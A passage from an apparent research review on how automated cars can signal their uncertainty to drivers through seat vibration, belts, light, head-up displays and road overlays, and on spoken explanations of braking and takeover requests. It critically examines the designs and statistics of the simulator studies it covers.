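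Everyone drove through the same sequence of fog levels, so the sequence cannot explain the differences between the two groups, but it does limit how far the results generalise. Kunze and colleagues put the worst conditions near the end so that drivers would have time to become complacent. As a result, the study included no takeovers after fog that thickened gradually, after a long spell at a high level, or at either of the middle levels.

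### An experiment to separate them

An experiment with four groups of drivers could separate the two explanations. One group would get neither the flash nor the heartbeat, one only a flash when the fog thickened, one only the heartbeat, and one both. Before the drive, all four groups would learn that fog impairs the car's sensors, so that none had better background knowledge.

The flash would need a clear meaning, which an existing design could supply. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested a monitoring request, which asks drivers to watch the road because they may soon have to take over. It came 12 seconds before a zebra crossing, and a takeover request followed seven seconds later only if pedestrians were crossing. The flash-only group needs the same kind of signal, one that prompts drivers to look up without giving a level of confidence.

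The experimenter would also have to vary the time between the last rise in uncertainty and the takeover request, for example 10 seconds for some drivers and three minutes for others. A flash lasts only half a second, so if it produced most of the benefit, drivers should be less well prepared after three minutes than after 10 seconds. Drivers can check a heartbeat that stays at 140 at any time, so if the level itself matters, its benefit should last longer.

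In a second set of drives, the automation would fail while the display showed 50, 80, 110 or 140 beats per minute. The same thick fog would surround the stationary vehicle each time, so that it was equally hard to see. The heartbeat would sometimes be wrong, as a real confidence estimate would be. If drivers respond to the displayed rate, those at 110 should be better prepared than those at 80. Failures at 50 would show whether a reassuring display does harm.

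Each driver should face only one failure, since the first would change how they watched for the next, so the experiment needs many drivers. The combined effect of flash and heartbeat in Kunze's data was about 0.77 standard deviations. If each contributed half of that and the two effects added up, the four groups would need just over 200 drivers in total for an 80% chance of detecting either one, about six times as many as Kunze had. The second set of drives would need more drivers. If the flash accounted for most of the benefit, a car could omit the heartbeat, and its driver would not have to keep checking it.

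## Confidence signals felt, heard or shown in the driver's view

The drivers in Kunze's fog experiment disliked having to keep checking the dashboard for changes in the heartbeat. A signal that reaches people while they are looking at a film or a tablet would spare them that effort. Researchers have tried vibration, light, sound and images in the driver's forward view. In most tests people rated the signals, and in a few the researchers measured where people looked or how they drove. The evidence about takeovers comes almost entirely from one of Kunze's later experiments.

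### Vibration in the seat

Kunze, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Preliminary Evaluation of Variables for Communicating Uncertainties Using a Haptic Seat*, fitted a simulator seat with 12 small vibration motors: six in the seat pan, four in the backrest and two in the side bolsters. They wanted an interface that would stay unobtrusive and attract attention only when the car's uncertainty crossed a threshold. Twenty-five people sat in the seat while the simulated car drove itself, and felt each of eight vibration patterns three times. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a pattern conveyed rising uncertainty and, separately, falling uncertainty.

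| Pattern | "Uncertainty is rising" | "Uncertainty is falling" |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration grows stronger | 5.68 | 2.20 |
| Vibration grows weaker | 4.88 | 3.04 |
| Vibration moves up the seat | 5.08 | 2.64 |
| Vibration moves down the seat | 4.64 | 3.24 |
| Vibration in the backrest | 4.80 | 2.64 |
| Vibration in the seat pan | 4.64 | 3.28 |
| Long bursts, short pauses | 5.36 | 2.20 |
| Short bursts, long pauses | 4.08 | 3.32 |

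The eight vibration patterns formed four pairs of opposites, but people on average took all of them to mean rising uncertainty. Even fading vibration suggested a rise more than a fall. Kunze and colleagues recommended two patterns for signalling a rise: vibration that grows stronger, and three-second bursts with half-second pauses. They advised against using vibration to signal a fall.

The procedure may have contributed to this result. The seat was still before each pattern, so even the fading vibration began abruptly, and people may have paid more attention to the start than to the fade. They might read a fade correctly if the seat were already vibrating, but few drivers would want that. The participants also had nothing else to do, so their ratings don't show whether someone absorbed in a film would notice the patterns or tell them apart.

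### Signalling that the doubt has passed

A driver who puts a tablet aside when fog thickens needs a way to know when to pick it up again. Missing a fall in the automation's uncertainty is less serious than missing a rise, because the driver loses only free time. But a badly chosen signal for a fall could be worse than none. If drivers mistake it for a new warning, they will look up just as the road gets easier and may start to take real warnings less seriously.

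A visible scale avoids this confusion because it shows a drop in confidence as clearly as a rise. For example, Faltaous and colleagues studied a continuous reliability bar and drew design guidelines from it in 2018. *Feeling Uncertain* lists their study among those that improved trust calibration. But drivers have to look at the bar to notice a drop.

Ending the vibration could also serve as the all-clear, but the driver couldn't tell whether the seat had stopped because the uncertainty had fallen or because a three-second burst had ended. *Feeling Uncertain* describes a related problem with systems that stop signalling when they estimate that the driver already has a good view of the traffic. The driver then can't tell whether the system has detected nothing or has withheld a signal as unnecessary.

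Light can show uncertainty rising or falling without seeming like a new alarm. The final design in Kunze's thesis combined a vibrating seat with a light strip that drivers could notice without looking straight at it. The seat vibrated only at the highest level of uncertainty, so it didn't have to signal small rises or any falls.

Kunze used a driving simulator to compare this design with the heartbeat display. According to Kunze's thesis, drivers with the light and vibration made fewer monitoring glances and reported less effort, while the benefits for driving performance and trust remained. *Feeling Uncertain* describes the same experiment as showing better takeovers, but doesn't make clear whether they were better than with the heartbeat display or with no display. The thesis's more modest claim still makes the design attractive, since drivers got similar benefits with less effort. The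 comparison can't show how much the light and the vibration each contributed.

*Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023) tested visual, sound and vibration signals of the car's confidence separately against no signal, with 34 people in virtual reality. Sound and vibration improved ratings of user experience, trust and perceived safety. People also interacted less with their other task when they received confidence information in critical situations, which is what such a signal should achieve. The higher trust is harder to interpret because, as with the confused face in the 2013 experiment, people may have been rating the warning more than the driving.

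### A belt that becomes vaguer when the sensors do

The signals described so far give an overall level of doubt. The vibrating belt in *Feeling Uncertain* instead alerted drivers to other vehicles, and its signals became less specific when the sensors were less certain. The study's 14 drivers steered and braked themselves throughout, so there were no takeovers.

When the sensors could locate an approaching vehicle precisely, one of the belt's 16 motors vibrated on the side of the waist that matched the vehicle's direction and lane. The vibration began nine seconds before a possible collision and grew stronger as the time ran out. When the sensors could detect a vehicle but not its lane, the vibration swept back and forth across the part of the belt that covered both lanes. The width of the sweep showed the driver how uncertain the vehicle's position was.

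The main test took place in darkness and thick fog, with about 33 metres of visibility. Drivers tried to hold 120 km/h and came up behind unlit vehicles travelling at 80 km/h. Drivers had to avoid vehicles ahead in the right-hand lane, and the averages below are for those vehicles.

| What the belt signalled | First signal | Minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the vehicle was within 33 metres | About 3 seconds away | 1.24 s |
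| The vehicle's rough direction | 9 seconds away | 2.59 s |
| The vehicle's exact lane | 9 seconds away | 3.92 s |

The vague signal more than doubled the safety margin, but the comparison doesn't show that expressing uncertainty helped, because any early warning might have helped. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, nine seconds correspond to 100 metres, so drivers with the vague signal learned of the vehicle 67 metres earlier than those with no long-range signal. A stricter test would compare the sweep with a belt that picks the likelier lane and signals it as if it were certain. Larger margins with the sweep would show that drivers benefited from knowing about the uncertainty.

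The three averages also suggest how drivers used the information. A vehicle came into view about three seconds before a possible collision. When the signal gave the exact lane, the average margin was larger than that, so many drivers probably moved out of the way before they could see the vehicle. When the signal was vague, the average margin was slightly smaller than three seconds, which would make sense if drivers got ready but waited to see which lane was blocked.

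The precise signal gave drivers 1.3 seconds more, but they rated it and the vague signal similarly for usefulness and satisfaction, and the difference in workload was not significant either. The study had only 14 drivers, almost all men with technical training, so the ratings could have missed a real difference. Still, a designer who had only the ratings might have concluded that the two signals were equally good.

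In a second scenario, rain impaired the belt's sensors but hardly affected the drivers' view. The vague signal then made no significant difference to workload. Drivers rated the belt as more useful with the signal than without it, but their average rating with the signal was only neutral. This fits the idea that drivers gain most from information they can't get by looking up.

### Bars beside a film, or a film that stops

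A head-up display projects images into the driver's forward view. In the 2024 study that Seeing Machines summarised, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues tested whether showing uncertainty next to a film would make people look at the road more. Their 215 participants watched short documentaries on a simulated head-up display while a 14-minute video showed a drive through a city and its suburbs.

The participants formed four groups. One saw only the documentaries. Another also saw wing-shaped bars beside the picture. The bars grew and changed from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the message "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty passed a threshold, while the sound continued. The last group had both the bars and the interruptions. The uncertainty level came from 18 experts who had watched the drive and rated it continuously with a mouse wheel, so it reflected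 how demanding they found the traffic rather than a car's own estimate.

| Group | Time looking at the film display | Part of that time when uncertainty was low or medium |
|---|---|---|
| Film only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Film with bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Film with interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Film with both | 355 s | 332 s |

The bars alone did not make people look away from the film. The group with only the bars watched it 39 seconds longer than the group with no signal, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The evidence for the claim that a display alone may reduce attention to the road is therefore weak. It comes partly from the first author's review of gaze heatmaps, in which the bars-only group seemed slow to look at a pedestrian near the end of the drive.

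The interruptions had a clearer effect, which lasted after the film resumed. The group with interruptions looked at the film for 97 seconds less than the group that had only the film, and 78 of those seconds fell in periods when the film was playing for everyone. Gerber and colleagues describe these continued looks at the road as "echoes" of the interruptions. Adding the bars to the interruptions reduced viewing time by another 22 seconds, but this difference was not significant.

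Interrupting the film seemed to do little harm. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the system's usability or in how many questions about the documentaries they got wrong. However, they also noticed similar numbers of the roadside markers that the researchers had asked them to watch for, so the benefit of the extra looks is still unproven. The markers are a poor test of awareness, because they were there mainly to give people a reason to look up. The study reports no takeovers, and the researchers couldn't distinguish people watching the film from people looking through the semi-transparent picture at the road behind it.

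### Separate signals for steering and speed

A single level for the whole car, like the row of bars in the snow experiment, doesn't tell drivers which function has a problem. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which people judged several aids as a group, so one unreliable aid reduced their trust in the reliable ones. Function-specific displays might prevent this by helping drivers judge separately how much to trust each function, which Lee and See call specificity.

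Their design overlays two markings on the driver's view of the road. A large area along the lane represents steering, and a set of bars represents braking and accelerating. Because the markings appear on the road itself, drivers can in principle read them while watching the traffic. Kunze and colleagues cite research showing that head-up content detached from the scene tends to draw drivers' focus to itself, which could help explain why the bars beside the film had so little effect.

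To choose how the markings should look, the researchers asked 46 people to sort three versions of each by urgency. The versions differed in one of 11 visual features, such as size, colour, sharpness or speed of flashing. People then rated how well each feature suited the purpose, from 0 to 100. A change of colour from blue through purple to red was sorted most consistently and rated highest, averaging 83 for steering and 79 for speed. The next best features scored 68 and 59.

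The participants could compare all three colours side by side, but a driver who sees only purple has to remember whether another colour means something worse. The study also used still and animated pictures on a monitor, so it tested whether people could put the signals in order but not whether they would drive better with them.

Kunze's thesis reports a separate simulator experiment on uncertainty information about individual functions. Its main caution is that showing two signals instead of one adds to the driver's workload, because they can change independently. Kunze developed the road overlays partly to limit this extra workload, but the sorting task could not show whether they do.

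### Marking the doubtful car or pedestrian

More specific displays can show which road user the car is unsure about. The main tests of these displays focused on passengers of highly automated cars, so participants watched videos and never had to take over.

Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, drew the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other vehicles on the road. In their first online study, 280 people each watched one two-minute video of a simulated city drive. Twelve groups each saw a different design, which showed paths as a line, a double line or a widening cone, with or without colour and with or without fading. A thirteenth group saw no paths. In the coloured designs, blue near the vehicle turned to red further ahead, where the prediction was less certain.

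The overall comparison of the 13 groups found no significant differences in trust, perceived safety or mental workload. According to the abstract, colour conveys uncertainty best, but the researchers also acknowledge in the paper that no design was clearly the best. They chose a coloured line partly because earlier work supported it, and left out fading because people understood the faded designs less well. Each group had only about 20 people, so the study could have missed modest differences.

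The second study used real footage and a working prediction system with another 238 people. Viewers who saw the car's planned path rated their trust at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for those who did not. According to the abstract, perceived safety was also higher when viewers saw the predicted paths of other vehicles, but the tests in the results section found no significant difference.

All viewers watched the same drive, which the researchers had recorded while driving manually. Those who saw only the predicted paths of other vehicles rated the car's steering at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 5.14 for those who saw no paths. They also rated its braking and accelerating higher. If a display of uncertainty makes identical driving look better, it could encourage the excessive trust it was meant to prevent.

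The lines also left out some of the uncertainty. The system predicted six possible paths for each vehicle over the next three seconds and gave each path a probability, but the display showed only the most probable one to avoid clutter. If the system gave an oncoming car a 45% chance of going straight on and a 40% chance of turning across the driver's path, the display would show only the path straight on, although the driver most needs to know about the possible turn.

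Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, let viewers see the system's uncertainty through its mistakes. A computer-vision model coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and traffic signs yellow. Icons above pedestrians' heads showed whether the system expected them to cross. When the model missed a pedestrian or coloured the wrong area, viewers could see the error. Jansen and colleagues cite Woide and others, who found that information about detected vehicles builds trust only when people can check it against what they see.

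Fifty people watched an eight-minute drive every morning and evening for three days. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose too, from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. People's ratings of their own situation awareness and mental workload did not change significantly.

Everyone saw the overlays in every video, so the study can't show that the overlays caused the increase in trust. Watching six uneventful drives without overlays might have had the same effect. A group that watched the same videos without overlays would settle this. The same model processed the videos on all three days, so the higher trust is not evidence of better calibration. Testing calibration would take a more reliable and a less reliable system, as in the experiment with the confused face.

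It is still unclear whether these overlays would help in a takeover. They show viewers where to look, which could help a driver find a hazard faster. But they can also draw attention away from unmarked parts of the scene, including any pedestrian the system has missed. Drivers who have learned to look for red shapes might notice that pedestrian later than drivers with no display.

### Keeping a confidence signal apart from a takeover request

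A confidence signal is meant to prompt drivers to look up, or at least to be ready to, without requiring them to drive as a takeover request does. Designers who look for the clearest signal of rising uncertainty can easily choose one that resembles a takeover request.

In a pilot study for the test of road overlays, people struggled with the ideas of system uncertainty and reliability, so Kunze and colleagues asked the participants to sort the overlay pictures by urgency instead. Red did well as a sign of urgency, but a takeover request is the most urgent signal of all and is likely to be red too. In the fog experiment, the uncertainty signal and the takeover request both turned the screen red.

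Urgency can even reverse the meaning of a signal. In research on maps, people associated blurred edges with uncertain information. In the sorting task, participants tended to place the sharp-edged markings at the urgent end, so drivers could take a blurred marking on the road to mean either that the car is unsure or that the matter is less pressing.

Long, strong seat vibrations worked well for conveying rising uncertainty, but they could also be confused with takeover requests, because other researchers have used vibrating seats for those. Reserving vibration for the highest level of uncertainty, as Kunze did with the light strip, makes it rarer. But drivers would then feel it when a takeover request is most likely and confusing the two would matter most.

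One way to distinguish a request to look from a takeover request is to name the action. "Check environment" tells drivers to look without telling them to steer, as does the monitoring request that Lu and colleagues tested. However, reading or hearing words takes longer than feeling a vibration. A car could use a vibration or tone to get the driver's attention and words to say what to do, as long as the takeover request has its own vibration or tone.

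Researchers testing such a combination would have to count two kinds of error. Some drivers may take over when they only need to watch the road, which could be dangerous if they grab the wheel in a hurry. Kunze's fog experiment could not have recorded this error because its drivers had no way to take over early. Other drivers may only look up when they should take over, and this error is likely to become more common with experience if confidence signals far outnumber takeover requests. A driver who has felt the seat vibrate 20 times and never needed to do more than look at the road will probably only look at the next vibration too. If that vibration is a takeover request, the driver will lose part of the time budget by looking without acting.

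## Explaining what the car did, and explaining a takeover afterwards

Words can identify the problem, while most of the confidence signals tested so far show only how unsure the car is. Researchers first tested spoken explanations of actions the car took by itself, such as emergency braking. Later they tested explanations of takeover requests, given after the driver had responded.

### What to tell drivers when the car brakes

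In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 university students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. They steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalking pedestrian suddenly appeared. The car never asked anyone to take over, and its messages explained something it was already handling. A takeover request needs the driver to act, so the results apply to such requests only by analogy.

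About a second before the car braked, one group heard what it was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard no message.

Koo and colleagues compared the groups on six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. Only the number of times drivers ran over the edge of the road differed significantly. Drivers who heard only the action did so 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues say in their abstract that reasons improved driving, but drivers who heard only the reason drove better only than those who heard only the action, and did not differ from those who heard no message.

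Even the difference in road-edge excursions is less certain than it looks, because the reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which would rise to about 0.065 after correcting for six measures. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they became passive about steering too. That is plausible, but the researchers did not ask drivers who they thought was in charge.

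By contrast, drivers who heard a reason, with or without a description of the car's action, agreed more strongly that words such as "intelligent" and "reliable" described the car. Their average score was 24.3, apparently out of 40, compared with 21.4 for the other drivers.

The researchers combined anxiety with annoyance and frustration in a single score, so the effect on anxiety alone is unknown. They report that drivers felt worst when they were told both the action and the reason, and best when they were not told the action. The published numbers fit this only if high scores mean worse feelings, but the paper defines high scores as better feelings. The paper also misreports the p-value as below 0.001, when the test statistic corresponds to about 0.018.

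Taken at face value, the results show a trade-off for designers. Drivers had the fewest road-edge excursions with the most unpleasant message, and the message they preferred did not improve their driving compared with no message. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both the action and the reason when safety is critical, and perhaps only the reason when it is not.

Drivers might have disliked the combined message because of its length. Its seven words take about 2.6 seconds to say, so it was probably still playing when the car began to brake, whereas "Obstacle ahead" would have finished by then. Starting the message earlier might therefore reduce the discomfort, though this would not be possible when a pedestrian steps out without warning.

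### How much detail people want

People seem to mind a longer message less when they only have to watch. *Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025) reports interviews with 17 American drivers who had watched three short videos of an automated car. All five who heard both the action and the reason described the experience positively, although some worried about too much information in busy traffic. Two of the five who heard only reasons said they could not tell what the car would do, since a reason such as "Severe accident ahead" could lead it to stop or to take another route.

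The groups were far too small to show which message is best, but the objection applies to takeovers too.

A fuller explanation can also take more effort to absorb. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) tested explanations based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. People reported the most trust with explanations at the second level, comprehension, but these explanations also led them to rate their mental workload higher. The researchers suggest people were actively working out what the explanation meant.

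*When more is less* tested three amounts of information from an in-car assistant with 48 participants in a simulated Level 3 car. The amount affected how soon drivers took over, how well they kept their lane and how smoothly they drove. Drivers took longer to take over when the assistant was more reliable, perhaps because they relied on it more. Designers therefore can't assume that giving drivers more information will make them take over sooner.

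### Explaining before or after the car acts

*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations in a simulated Level 4 car, which did all the driving and never needed the driver to take over. Each of the 32 participants went on four drives. The car explained its actions seven seconds beforehand on one drive, explained them within a second afterwards on another, gave no explanation on a third, and explained what it intended to do and asked for permission on the fourth.

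People trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it did so afterwards (p = 0.018) or not at all (p = 0.013). Taken together, the two drives with an explanation but no request for permission did not produce more trust than the drive with no explanation. Neither anxiety nor mental workload differed significantly between the four drives. In a 2016 experiment by Koo and others, by contrast, giving a reason before automatic braking lowered drivers' anxiety. Du and colleagues suggest the results differ because braking is more alarming for someone who is driving than for someone who has handed over all the driving.

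When people ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the one where the car asked for permission above the drives with a late explanation or none. But they rated the car as less intelligent when it asked than when it simply explained what it was about to do.

Du and colleagues conclude that an explanation has to come before the action to increase trust. However, the drives differed in more than timing, because each had its own set of events:

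| Explanation | What happened during the drive |
|---|---|
| None | The car changed route, slowed behind a swerving vehicle and changed lanes to avoid a parked police car |
| Seven seconds before | The car slowed for an oversized vehicle, avoided a traffic jam and stopped for a police car |
| Within a second after | The car changed lanes to avoid a parked police car and a suddenly stopped truck, and changed route to avoid a hazard |
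| Before, with a request for permission | The car asked whether to stop for a police car, avoid a road with unclear markings and slow down for a vehicle with its hazard lights on |

Slowing down behind an oversized vehicle may look more careful than changing lanes around a truck that has just stopped. If so, drivers might have trusted the car more in the second drive even without an explanation. Researchers could rule this out by pairing each event equally often with an early explanation, a late one and none.

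If the effect of timing is real, one reason may be that an early explanation gives people a prediction to check. They hear that the car will slow down for an oversized vehicle, then watch it do so. An explanation afterwards may be just as accurate, but it doesn't show that the car can anticipate anything.

*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 articles, also recommends explaining before an action, and finds that giving reasons is more effective than describing what the car is doing. But a car that detects a stationary vehicle seven seconds ahead cannot explain the takeover seven seconds before asking for it. A full explanation may then have to wait until the driver is safely in control.

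### Three takeovers explained afterwards

Körber, Bengler and Prasch (2017), in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, tested explanations of this kind in a driving simulator. They were concerned that repeated takeover requests might undermine people's trust in and acceptance of automated cars. Forty participants each went through three takeovers, and half were told the reason after each request. The causes, one of which was roadworks, varied in how obvious they were.

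Participants rated their acceptance of the system before and after the drive, and their trust before and after each takeover. Acceptance was equally high before and after the drive, with or without explanations. Trust fell after the takeover at the roadworks among drivers who received explanations, but did not change after any of the three takeovers among those who received none. Drivers who received explanations did, however, feel more strongly that they had understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers.

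Körber and colleagues conclude that the explanations had no impact on trust or acceptance. The fall in trust at the roadworks is compatible with this conclusion, because a significant change in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differed. Trust might have fallen slightly in both groups but been statistically significant in only one. Two groups and three takeovers also give six chances to find a change. If each test were independent and had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%.

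The experiment could also have missed a real benefit. With 20 people in each group, a simple comparison of the groups' ratings has an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the chance is about one in three. Comparing each driver's ratings before and after a takeover can be more sensitive, but the result still can't rule out a modest effect.

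Acceptance may have had little room to improve because it was already high before the drive. The takeovers did not lower trust among drivers who received no explanation, so there was no lost trust for an explanation to restore. Kraus et al., however, found that trust fell after takeovers and malfunctions and then recovered, so in a similar test in their simulator, there would have been lost trust to restore.

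The visible causes probably weakened the test further, because a driver who has just steered past a row of cones learns little from hearing that there were roadworks. Averaging the results over all three takeovers would then dilute any benefit from explaining a less obvious cause.

Du and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect on trust to the timing of the explanations. That fits their own results, but the two experiments also differed more basically in what the car explained. In Du's experiment, the car explained how it was handling a problem, while in Körber's it explained why the driver had to take over. Even when perfectly timed, an explanation of a takeover tells drivers about something the car can't do.

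### Feeling informed and trusting the right amount

Drivers unsurprisingly felt they understood the takeovers better after someone told them the reasons. But this feeling is about past takeovers, and calibrated trust depends on judging what the car will be able to do next.

Suppose a car hands back control at roadworks because temporary yellow lane markings cross the old white ones. Afterwards it gives roadworks as the reason. One driver concludes that the car can't handle any roadworks, and another that it can't handle narrow lanes. Both may feel they understand the car, but the first will expect a takeover at all roadworks, even where the markings are clear, and the second may be surprised by one where the lanes are wide but the markings conflict.

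Asking drivers how well they feel they understand the car would not reveal either mistake. It would be better to show them pictures of several new roads and ask where they expect the car to hand back control. If explanations made drivers more confident in their answers but no more accurate, the drivers would only feel that they understood the car better.

Explanations may also make a car seem more capable than it is. In the interviews, four of the five people who heard only reasons said the reasons reassured them about the car's ability to deal with the road. The car they watched drove correctly throughout, so their confidence may have been justified. But a car can also give a convincing reason for a bad decision, and people may not notice that the decision is bad.

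Drivers' ratings can also differ from their behaviour. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, an in-car assistant gave drivers of a simulated Level 3 car information about takeover requests. Its reliability did not change how much drivers said they trusted it. But when they had to ask for the information, they complied with fewer takeover requests if the assistant was right 67% of the time than if it was always right. When it told them both what was happening and why without being asked, they complied equally often at either level of reliability.

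The ready-made explanations may have made drivers less sensitive to the assistant's mistakes, which would be bad for trust calibration. However, complying less often isn't necessarily better. A Level 3 driver has to respond to a takeover request even when the stated reason is wrong, because the request may still be justified. The ideal driver would doubt the wrong explanation and take over anyway, so how often drivers comply can't show whether their trust is well calibrated.

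### Why an explanation should not always raise trust

Whether trust should rise or fall depends on what drivers learn:

| What the driver learns afterwards | Appropriate change in trust |
|---|---|
| The mapped road had ended | Little or none on mapped roads |
| The car couldn't follow the lanes through roadworks | Lower at similar roadworks, but not elsewhere |
| Dirt had blocked a sensor, which is now clean | Lower when the sensor may be dirty |
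| The car mistook a shadow for an obstacle | Lower where shadows could cause the same mistake |

Some drivers may also have suspected a worse problem than the real one before they got the explanation. A driver who thought the whole system had failed should trust it more after learning that the mapped road had ended, while one who had assumed the car could handle everything should trust it less. As with the confidence displays, these opposite changes can offset each other in an average.

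A single question about trust can miss a useful change even in one driver. A driver might trust the car at 80% everywhere before an explanation, then at 40% at roadworks and still 80% on clear roads afterwards. If roadworks make up a tenth of the driver's usual route, overall trust falls from 80% to 76%. A small study would probably miss this, although the driver now knows much better when to expect a takeover. In Lee and See's terms, the driver's trust has better resolution.

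This gives a more favourable interpretation of Körber's results. Trust fell among drivers who had received an explanation for the takeover at the roadworks, and if the fall was real, they may have learned about a limit that they would meet again. But they may also have overreacted and come to trust the car less everywhere. Researchers would need to ask separately about trust at roadworks and on clear roads to tell which happened.

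A carmaker that judged explanations only by whether they raised trust might make them vaguer. Drivers are less likely to blame the car if told that conditions were unsuitable than if told that it mistook a shadow for an obstacle.

### Preparing for the next takeover

An explanation given after a takeover comes too late to help drivers decide between braking and steering, but it can prepare them for the next takeover if it tells them what to look out for. For example, drivers who know that the car has trouble with conflicting lane markings can put down a tablet when they see temporary yellow lines ahead, before any takeover request. For this purpose, "temporary lane markings crossed the old ones" is more useful than "roadworks".

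Explaining a takeover afterwards can also stop drivers from dismissing a justified request as a false alarm. Someone who takes over, sees an empty road and never learns why the car asked may respond less urgently next time. Learning that a sensor had failed would show them that the request was justified even though the road was clear. If the request was a mistake, the car should tell the driver, even though the driver may then trust the car less.

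The car should wait until a takeover is over to explain it. Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied cars that override their drivers, and found that people looked at the display more often when the car took control away from them than when it blocked their control. Drivers may also look at the display for an explanation after an unexpected takeover request, when they have to watch the road. A short spoken explanation once the car is steady in its lane would let them keep their eyes on the road. Longer details could wait until the car is parked.

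There is some evidence that giving drivers explanations at every stage of a takeover leads to steadier driving. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), which describes a dataset from a simulator study with 64 participants, compares a basic interface with one that gave explanations before, during and after a Level 3 takeover. Drivers with the explanations did not take over significantly faster, but their steering angle varied 58% less and their sideways speed 46% less. Since these drivers received explanations at all three stages, the result doesn't show whether the later ones helped.

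The same drivers reported much more trust at every stage. The researchers suggest the explanations may have helped calibrate their trust, but higher ratings alone are not evidence of better calibration.

To test explanations given afterwards, an experimenter could put all drivers through the same takeover and explain it to only half of them. Both groups would later face takeovers with the same cause and with a new one. If the drivers who got the explanation looked up earlier and took over more safely only when the cause was the same, they would have learned something specific about the car. If they did better with both causes, they might just have become more alert. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% probability would take about 64 drivers in each group, more than three times as many as Körber had.

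Such an experiment would probably last an hour or two, but on real roads months might pass before the same problem causes another takeover. By then, many drivers will have forgotten the explanation. When map or traffic data show the problem ahead, the car could remind them of the explanation before it asks them to take over.

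## Giving the reason with the takeover request or ahead of it

A car that detects a problem early enough can explain the takeover before the driver has to act. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) outlined a system that could do this and tested in a simulator whether drivers would want it.

### How planning ahead could produce a warning and a reason

The outlined system has three parts. A planning program uses a simplified description of the road and traffic to search ahead and estimate how likely the car is to reach a situation it can't handle. A second program checks whether a predicted situation is critical, using description logic, a formal language for definitions and facts from which a computer can draw conclusions. A third program turns the conclusion into a sentence.

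Suppose an automated car has to change lanes before roadworks, and a red car ahead has changed lanes three times in the past ten seconds. One rule might classify a vehicle that changes lanes that often as erratic, and another might classify an erratic vehicle near a lane closure as critical. If the planner predicts that the automated car will reach the closure just behind the red car in 30 seconds, it can warn the driver now. The rules that triggered the warning also contain the reason for it, so the third program only has to put that reason into words, rather than make up a plausible one afterwards.

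Wiehr and colleagues wrote the messages themselves and played them at fixed times, so the results show how drivers reacted to such messages, but not whether a car could produce them reliably.

### An early notice mattered more than an explanation

Twenty-three people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while the simulated car drove towards roadworks. The takeover request was always a beep, 15 seconds before the roadworks. Everyone tried four versions, ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and rated the time pressure they had felt on a 20-point scale.

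| Version | 30 seconds before | 15 seconds before | Average rank | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Explanation | Nothing | Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early notice | Notice of a request in 15 seconds | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Both | Notice and explanation | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Wiehr and colleagues conclude that drivers preferred an early notice and spoken explanations, but the evidence for the notice is much stronger. On average, drivers ranked versions with the notice 1.4 places higher than those without it, and versions with the explanation only about half a place higher than those without it. Adding the explanation to the notice made almost no difference (p = 0.648). Adding it to the beep made a larger difference, but it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

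The explanation may even have cancelled one benefit of the early notice. Drivers felt least rushed when they got the notice alone, but those who also heard the explanation felt about as rushed as those who got an explanation with no notice. Wiehr and colleagues correctly say that drivers felt most rushed with only a beep, though the notice-only version differed more from the rest. Eight of the 23 drivers said in interviews that the combined version took too long or contained too much information.

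The length of the explanation makes this easy to believe. One example, in its published English translation, described the erratic red car, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and ended by telling the participant to take over before the roadworks. Its 35 words would take 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. When the explanation followed the beep, it would have filled nearly all the time before the roadworks, with the instruction to take over starting almost ten seconds in. One participant understood the beep but then "forgot because the explanation distracted me".

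Drivers may also have wanted to check what they had heard. According to the paper, the other car appeared only after the beep, so drivers who were told about it 15 seconds earlier may have been looking for a car that wasn't there yet. A planner that predicts trouble beyond the driver's view would often cause the same problem.

Wiehr and colleagues report preferences, workload and trust, but no takeover times or crashes. Trust did not differ significantly between the versions. The experiment could have missed modest differences because the pandemic stopped it at 23 of the 48 planned participants.

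### What a spoken reason costs

Few urgent takeovers allow 15 seconds. If the driver has seven seconds to take over, a ten-word message spoken at 150 words a minute takes four and leaves three. The driver can look up and reach for the wheel while listening, so those four seconds are not necessarily lost. How much time is lost depends on what the driver does during the message and on when the useful words come.

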